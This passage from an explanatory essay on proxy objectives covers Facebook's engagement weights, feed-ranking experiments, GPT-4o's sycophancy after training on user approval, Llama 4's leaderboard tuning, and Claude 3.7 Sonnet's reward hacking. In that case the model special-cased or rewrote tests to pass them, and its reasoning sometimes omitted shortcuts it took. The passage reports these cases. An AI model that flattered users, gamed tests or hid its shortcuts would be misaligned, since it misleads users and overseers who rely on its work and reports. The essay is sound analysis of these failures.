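| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

To count as significant, a comment needed at least five different words or word-like units. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

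Facebook gave reactions more points than likes because it took a reaction as a sign that the post had made a stronger emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). An angry face counted as much as a heart, and a long comment added 30 points whether it praised the post or complained about it.

Suppose a holiday photo gets 100 likes, while an insulting article gets 2 likes, 20 angry reactions and 8 long comments from people objecting to it.

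| | Holiday photo | Insulting article |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 × 1 = 100 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Significant comments | 0 | 8 × 30 = 240 |
| Total | 100 | 342 |

The article scores far higher than the photo, although 100 people liked the photo and almost everyone who responded to the article resented it. Adjusting for closeness doesn't necessarily change the order. If the likes count in full and every response to the article comes from a stranger, the article still gets 342 × 0.3, or about 103 points, which keeps it ahead of the photo.

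The real ranking was more complicated than this example, which shows only the direction of the points' effect. Facebook had to predict how each user would respond to a post, and *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts the number of variables at more than 10,000.

#### What people inside and outside noticed

Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that its new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example, according to the Wall Street Journal (2021), was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, the company struggled to find an audience for its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti had a stake in the ranking because BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook,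 but the post he complained about had done well.

Nieman Lab also cites a 2019 report that found articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen after the change, and angry reactions dominated many pages. This is suggestive, but the report compared different periods without a control group, and American politics also changed over those years.

By April 2019, some of Facebook's own researchers suspected a problem, according to a Canal Meio news story about documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked. An undated internal Facebook document discusses a link between reshare depth (how many times people have passed a post along) and misinformation and inflammatory content. Staff proposed extending a ranking change for political and health posts to all posts in some countries they considered at risk. One colleague asked whether the link held outside the United States, since the document's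 chart covered only American data.

Gizmodo, which published some of the documents, calls the record unfiltered but fragmented. The documents are good evidence of the weights and of some employees' concerns, but weaker evidence of how much the formula changed what people saw, because a memo expressing concern doesn't test the formula's effect.

#### Later changes and Facebook's reply

In 2019 Facebook considered reducing the weight of reactions but dropped the idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. It cut the weight to 1.5 times that of a like in 2020. Later it reduced the weight of an angry reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short commentary on the Washington Post's coverage.

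*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) began the coverage that made the angry emoji famous, but the points for long comments may have mattered more. The insulting article would still earn 272 points with the 2020 weight for reactions and everything else unchanged, and 242 with no points for anger at all.

Facebook defended the system. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said in the story on Canal Meio's site that the company had tested several versions before launch, still aimed to prioritise posts that prompt interaction between family and friends, and kept refining the formula in response to research and users' feedback. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, accepted that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. According to The Hill, he said a separate team at Facebook tracked such problems and tried to reduce them.

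### Experiments on what feeds do to people

Researchers can compare feeds to learn what users would have seen, or thought, under a different ranking, which documents cannot show. Twitter made this fairly easy by offering two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts a user followed, in chronological order. The other ranked posts by the engagement Twitter expected from the user, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

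Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers obtained the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

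Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed's ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD each. Reading them made people feel 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents.

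Participants nevertheless liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD. On the same bell-curve assumption, they would prefer the ranked tweet about 52% of the time. But they rated Twitter's selection of political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological one, even though it was meant to suit them personally.

Milli and colleagues note that, in Twitter's internal tests, users spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore raised the proxy even though users said they wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. The comparison only partly controls for whom people follow. Some participants had probably found accounts they follow through the ranked feed, and writers may have learned to post what the ranking rewards. Both would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one and hide part of the algorithm's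 effect.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated tweets one at a time, immediately after reading them, so the study cannot show whether the bad feelings lasted.

#### The null result on Facebook and Instagram

A much larger project looked for lasting effects. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change.

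Guess and colleagues surveyed people between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, so their study tests lasting change better than a rating taken right after each tweet. Grossmann (2023) reports in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* that related experiments from the same collaboration, which reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, also left political attitudes unchanged.

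Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, disputed which algorithm the experiment had tested. Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not accounted for them. People who kept the ranked feed may therefore have seen less misinformation than in an ordinary month, which would make Facebook's usual algorithm look better than it was.

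According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta funded the original study and supplied 12 of its co-authors but did not have the right to approve it before publication. Courthouse News reported that *Science*, which had published the study, ran the criticism with an editorial and a response from the original team.

The criticism weakens the study's findings about misinformation more than its null result on attitudes. It also makes the null result less general, because the study covered one unusual election period during which the algorithm changed.

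#### Switching the algorithm on instead of off

Researchers can learn little about how an algorithm first affected people by removing it later. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of turning X's ranked feed on and of turning it off, without the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly three quarters had used the ranked feed before the study.

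The results below are in standard deviations. Each compares people who had to switch feeds with similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
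| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome in the table except partisanship and hostility, while switching it off had none. People who moved to the ranked feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises from whom people chose to follow. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservatives and political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People new to it began following more conservative activists. Those who left it kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of what it had introduced them to. If Facebook works in a similar way, an experiment that only switches its algorithm off could find no effect even though the algorithm had earlier changed people's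 views.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. The effects of switching the algorithmic feed on come from about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed, and who may respond differently from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. A small sample cannot explain the lack of effect from switching the algorithmic feed off, though, because that comparison included about 3,800 people.

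#### Changing only the hostile posts

A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of hostile content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only participants' exposure to hostile content. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, and a language model scored the political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what people saw.

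The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Reranking took place only in the last seven days. For some participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, reducing exposure to them by 91%. For others, it inserted extra hostile posts, increasing exposure by 23%. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the warming effect from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports changes of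 about two degrees in each direction for the version published in *Science* in 2025.

In surveys placed inside the feed, participants' anger also changed by about five points on a 100-point scale, but the changes had faded by the end of the experiment. Since 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X, they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

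This experiment shows that the mix of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's algorithm was favouring hostility. In the 2024 version of the paper, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore put more political posts in a feed without favouring hostile ones. Milli and colleagues did find extra hostility in Twitter's ranked feed, but they studied an earlier version of the algorithm and looked at which posts it selected, not at how people responded to each kind.

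Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in visits, reposts or likes. The repost rate was 0.46% for users shown fewer hostile posts and 0.74% for the control group, but this difference could be due to chance. A loss of engagement too small for this experiment to detect might still matter to a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

### What outsiders and companies can each find out

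Information from inside Facebook showed that a long comment was worth 30 points, and that staff had considered cutting the weight of reactions but backed down. Nobody could have worked this out from watching a feed. The hospital audit, by contrast, found a bias that the manufacturer had apparently not looked for. The manufacturer already had the data, since it could confirm the bias on nearly 3.7 million patients once someone asked, but it had been judging its product by how well it predicted cost.

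Obermeyer and colleagues also had more access than most auditors, and they knew what the tool was predicting. Without that knowledge, they could have shown that it disadvantaged Black patients but would have had to guess why. Researchers who study social media feeds usually don't know this about the systems they study. Even if a platform publishes some of its code, as Twitter did in 2023, it can change the ranking during an experiment without telling anyone.

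Independent experiments also have practical limitations. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely largely on participants' word that they had stayed on their assigned feed, and 85% said they mostly or always had. Piccardi and colleagues could not search X for hostile posts to add, so they took them from other participants' feeds. A company can avoid these problems, but it also decides which experiments to allow. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that the European Union's Digital Services Act could give outside researchers better access.

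### Whose goal counts

One objection to saying that social media feeds pursue the wrong objective is that a platform earns money when people use it, so a feed that keeps them there is working as intended.

The objection is reasonable because the owner, developers and users may all want different things, but it applies only weakly to the hospital tool. The tool's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, which was also what hospitals and patients needed it to do. The manufacturer confirmed the problem and helped develop a different label, rather than arguing that cost was the real goal.

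Facebook's case is harder to judge, because a formula that rewarded arguments was not obviously a mistake if the company's owners wanted to reverse the fall in interactions. The internal document on reshares lists MSI among the company's core growth metrics. But rewarding the angry reaction seems a poor choice even for that purpose, since engagement did not fall when Facebook later removed its points.

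The developers said they wanted interaction that people would find meaningful. By that standard, the MSI formula probably counts as a wrong objective. The goal is on record, the proxy is known in detail, and the points clearly rewarded some posts that people resented. However, the evidence does not include a measurement of how meaningful people found their interactions before and after the change. Employees kept raising concerns and proposing different weights, which suggests that at least some of them took the stated goal seriously and did not treat it as only public relations.

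The political effects on X do not qualify as a case of a system pursuing the wrong objective, though their consequences may be large. Gauthier and colleagues show that the ranked feed changed opinions, but they do not show that its developers or users were trying to avoid this. The null result on Meta's platforms does not qualify either, because the ranked feeds raised engagement and the study found no corresponding harm to the attitudes it measured.

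Twitter's ranking partly pursued the wrong objective, if the standard is its users' goals. It showed people political tweets that they said they did not want, although it did slightly better overall than a chronological feed. A similar conflict with users' goals can arise when a developer optimises a chatbot for its users' approval.

Asking users directly does not settle what a feed should show them. Milli and colleagues had each participant rate roughly twenty tweets, then built a third feed from the ten that participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the participant's political opponents, including attacks on the participant's own side. The share of tweets attacking those opponents was about the same in both feeds.

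## OpenAI's account of how user approval made GPT-4o sycophantic

ChatGPT lets people rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings look like a better guide to what people want than the comments and reactions that social media companies use to rank posts, because the user is judging the answer itself. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the resulting version within days.

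OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, is a short apology with a list of planned fixes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, goes into the training and the decision to release.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not make a point of announcing it. They watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they reduced the problem without retraining by editing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

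According to OpenAI, as well as complimenting users, the faulty model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### How the reward changed

In its April post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its May post, it explained that the update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of these changes was the additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

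OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each of these changes had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift.

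An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks what is wrong with a business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted approval. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight of the primary reward and approval gets the rest, the total reward is

w × (primary reward) + (1 − w) × (approval).

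| Weight of the primary reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once w falls below 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery, and the primary reward still gives the candid answer a higher score by the same margin as before.

The same numbers show how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail together. The candid answer leads by 0.3 on the primary reward, and the flattering one leads by 0.4 on approval. Suppose the primary reward keeps its full weight and each change adds 0.4 times the approval score to the total. Either change alone gives the flattering answer an extra 0.16, which is less than its deficit of 0.3, so engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have seen no flattery. Both together give it an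 extra 0.32, so it narrowly beats the candid answer.

Lambert (2025), who writes a newsletter on how companies train language models, suggests a further cause in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was probably too easy to over-optimise. If so, GPT-4o was exploiting errors in the reward model's predictions as well as users' real taste for agreement. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up at all. People click thumbs-down when an answer frustrates them, so a thumbs-down is fairly clear evidence of a fault, but a user who enjoys a flattering answer has no reason to report a fault.

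### Why the release tests missed it

Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, including those on behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it.

The in-house experts who felt that something was slightly off did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, discourages it, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users.

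OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics because of a few experts' impressions. It launched the model, and a week later it said that decision was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. In the invented example, a model trained with too much weight on approval gives the flattering answer. An A/B test that then asks users whether they approve will score that model at 0.9 and a candid one at 0.5, so a worse training error produces a better test result. A release test can expose a bad reward only by measuring something the reward leaves out. The experts' impressions were the only check of this kind that found a problem. OpenAI thus reinforced the flattery in training and again when it chose what to release.

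Deciding whether to act on the testers' concerns was harder before the release than it seems in hindsight. Lambert points out that slightly odd models are common and their faults are hard to pin down, so a company that blocked every release on a hunch would block many good models. He also says the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate, in which case the users in the A/B test were partly right to like it.

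### How far to trust the company's explanation

OpenAI's posts do not give the weight of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, define the primary reward, or report a sycophancy score for the model before and after the update. OpenAI wrote the more detailed post within a week of the rollback and called it an early assessment. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether the ratings caused most of the sycophancy or whether memory and the other changes contributed as much. OpenAI could find out by retraining the model without the ratings and comparing the two versions, but it does not claim to have done this.

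A company also has an interest in presenting a scandal as a technical mistake. Lambert reports that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI thought OpenAI made the change intentionally and reversed it only because of the reaction. He disagrees, because people who train model behaviour at the leading companies told him they were not thinking at all about keeping users hooked, and because heavier use of ChatGPT costs OpenAI money. But those people are hardly neutral, and Lambert himself describes ChatGPT's extensive use as its biggest advantage, which OpenAI has to protect.

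The parts of OpenAI's account that embarrass the company are easier to believe, because a company trying only to protect its reputation would have had little reason to disclose them. OpenAI admitted that its testers had noticed something off, that it had no release test for sycophancy even though its own rules discouraged it, and that it released the update anyway. The Model Spec had also stated the intended goal before the update, which makes this a clearer case than Facebook's feed. How much each change contributed remains uncertain.

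### Do people really rate agreement highly?

Earlier research at Anthropic supports OpenAI's claim that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user challenged Claude 1.3 with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

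To find out whether human judgments were responsible for sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, in which people had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these labels. It was right for 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

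Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 popular misconceptions and prepared, for each, a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer agreeing with the mistake. The reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher in 45% of cases. These rates show how far a reward model can go wrong when answers are strongly optimised against it. They can't be applied to everyday conversation, because the researchers had used a reward model to help pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts.

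Crowd-workers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, and were less reliable on harder topics. But they were judging somebody else's misconception, unlike ChatGPT users, who click thumbs-up on answers to their own questions. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the over-optimisation curves, as saying that this difference is important and that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and rates the answer.

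Newer work suggests that human judgments are less to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how much each answer in three sets of human judgments validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating of two answers minus how often they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

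| Who judged the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-workers acting as the user (Anthropic's HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Real users of a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators from five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. But the largest figure in the table comes from people rating answers to their own questions after making a moral claim that did not hold up. This fits Schulman's suspicion, and it is the setting closest to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, a single cell of a table is weak evidence, and Chatbot Arena's users differ from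 the paid annotators in other ways.

A model could also learn sycophancy from judgments that were individually sensible. If most of the claims in the data are valid, people will rightly reward agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the model may then associate agreement in general with reward. That would be a form of goal misgeneralisation, and removing flattering examples from the data would not prevent it.

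#### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to sycophantic advice. They first measured how often 11 chatbots endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The chatbots sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. When users described harmful acts, including lying and forgery, the chatbots endorsed them 47% of the time.

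One of the Reddit writers had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. The Decoder, a news site covering AI, reports that GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned 2,405 American participants to receive chatbot advice that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour in a conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. The table gives the effect of sycophantic advice in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

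| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying how human the reply sounded | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People rated the advice more highly when it made them less willing to apologise. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as objective or fair. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites another experiment in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and thought they were less biased.

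Participants' preference in the live chat was modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, and most of them would hardly have noticed it. But even a small preference can have a large effect in training if it is consistent. The ratings in these experiments also resemble a thumbs-up because people gave them straight after a conversation, before they could learn how the advice had worked out.

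The study had no neutral condition, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Participants saw either approval or disapproval, so the results show only that people prefer being backed to being criticised. A tactful answer that covered both sides of the quarrel might have been rated as highly as the flattering one.

### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

OpenAI unintentionally rewarded user approval too much. In the same month, LMArena, the group that runs the chatbot leaderboard Chatbot Arena, disclosed that Meta had entered a model customised to appeal to the site's voters. Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a rating for each model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of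 their contests.

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an entry called Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this entry was an "experimental chat version" rather than the model Meta had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, which showed that it tended to write long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. It fell to fifth place after an adjustment for length and formatting. The downloadable version ranked 32nd.

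LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger. Meta had labelled it a conversational version, and, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions.

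The 2nd and 32nd places belong to different models, so the fall between them does not show that the custom model was a worse assistant than its rank suggested. The Decoder also warns that score differences on the site are often marginal and that some older models outranked widely used ones from Anthropic. The drop from 2nd to 5th is better evidence of a gap between votes and quality because it concerns a single model, though it is small. The Llama 4 case clearly shows that a developer can tune a model to win votes, but not how much usefulness, if any, the model loses as a result.

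#### Choosing the best of many entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private models on the site in the month before the Llama 4 launch. Large companies could test several versions anonymously and publish only the one they preferred. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, so the published model's score is partly luck.

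To measure how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% margin and the errors are independent, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. They also simulated the advantage of entering several variants, but reported both about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so it is safer to rely on the results from the real entries.

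Singh and several of the other researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed that the site was showing its model too rarely. LMArena rejected much of the paper. The Decoder reports that LMArena disputed the claim that submitting many variants automatically gives an advantage, and stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this response disappointing, because a company that can pick the highest-scoring of dozens of variants still has every reason to tailor its models to the leaderboard.

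Both sides may be partly right. If LMArena calculates the public score only from votes cast after the release, luck no longer inflates it. But the company has still chosen the version that most pleased the site's voters, much as OpenAI chose a version of GPT-4o that pleased its test users. Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of data from the site. Raising that data's share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that closely mimics the site, with limited benefit on other tasks.

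### What happened to sycophancy afterwards

In its April post, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and adjust its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. In its May post, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems of behaviour or personality even when A/B tests looked good, giving more weight to expert testers' impressions, and describing known limitations when announcing updates.

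Letting experts' negative impressions block a launch addresses the actual mistake, because evidence other than user approval can then stop a release. Measuring long-term satisfaction is a less certain remedy. It should count against advice that people come to regret, but it still measures approval, and a user may stay satisfied for years after a chatbot persuades them that they were right in a quarrel.

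Researchers have continued to find sycophancy in models released by several companies. Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed bad behaviour at rates of around 50%. A preprint of their study came out in October 2025, so the models were at least a year old by late 2026. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a 2025 test in which models agreed with a user who simply stated a wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven families of models. These figures can't show a trend because the studies asked different questions and defined sycophancy differently.

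OpenAI had said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the most recent measurements, from 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did find one. They gave 14 models the same questions with and without a profile of an invented user. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality had a similar effect, even when the personality was someone else's, while long stretches of impersonal analysis slightly reduced agreement. OpenAI's April plan for addressing sycophancy included offering users more personalisation. Choosing a blunt personality from a menu may well help, but a chatbot that remembers more about its user may flatter that user more.

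### Harm to users

OpenAI acknowledged that behaviour like the April model's could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky actions. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. OpenAI did not report in either post that the update had injured anyone, or give the results of any search for such cases.

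More serious allegations concern chatbots in general. Cheng and colleagues mention reports linking sycophantic AI to delusions, self-harm and suicide. They cite 2025 press reports of users sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers and of a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. A lawsuit or news report can show what a chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to show that a person would have been safe if it had written something else. The April update was also in use for only a few days, so harm that built up over months of conversation must have involved other versions too.

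In the experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made ordinary adults surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up to see whether participants repaired the relationship. They also designed the experiments to keep the risk to participants low, so the results are weak evidence of how sycophantic chatbots affect someone in a crisis.

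## Developers' accounts of training rewards that taught unwanted habits

Developers also reward models for things other than user approval. They reward coding models for passing tests, and may reward models with web access for using the web. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of four more unwanted habits that they blame at least partly on training. The companies could read the training transcripts and sometimes compare the scores, which outsiders can almost never do.

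### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the tests it had to pass

A coding agent writes a program, runs tests that check the program's results, and tries again if a test fails. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that works, but an agent can also pass by special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and treats them separately. For example, a function meant to calculate postage for any parcel might contain only the correct prices for the three parcels in the tests and fail on any other.

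The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's training and testing, says that the model occasionally made its code pass tests without solving the general problem. Most often the code simply returned the value the test expected, but sometimes the model rewrote the test to match its code's output. It typically resorted to these shortcuts after several attempts at a general solution had failed, particularly when the tests contradicted each other.

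Anthropic says without qualification that the behaviour came from reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It does not specify the reward in the card or say how often special-casing earned it. But its automated classifiers found the pattern in the training transcripts, so its explanation is based on more than the finished model's behaviour.

The way reinforcement learning scores attempts may explain why the habit would appear after repeated failure. Many methods score several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the average. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and one attempt passes by special-casing. If 90 of the others pass honestly, the average is 0.91, so the cheating attempt and every honest solution score only 0.09 above it. If all the others fail, the average is 0.01, so the cheating attempt scores 0.99 above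 it and is the only one reinforced. Tasks that are too hard for the model, or impossible, therefore reinforce cheating most strongly. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, but it fits the pattern in the card.

People who tried the model before its release did not notice the problem, because it was rare outside long coding sessions. Anthropic also found no reward hacking when it screened the model's written reasoning in 9,833 varied conversations. The company did find the habit in the training transcripts, and it made changes that it says greatly reduced it. It released the model knowing that some reward hacking remained, and advised customers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

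Anyone who asks for a postage function wants it to work on parcels other than those in the tests, so special-casing the tests goes against an obvious intention. It is less clear whether this misled anyone, because the model often, though not always, added a comment to the code saying that a line was a special case for a particular test. Programmers would have found the special-casing if they read the code, but not if they looked only at the test results.

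Another experiment in the card suggests that such openness can't be taken for granted. Researchers added clues to multiple-choice questions and, when the model switched to the answer a clue pointed to, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the clue. For clues that let the model exploit the scoring, the rate of mention was 0.00 on both sets of questions. A model can therefore take a shortcut without revealing it in its written reasoning.

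### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

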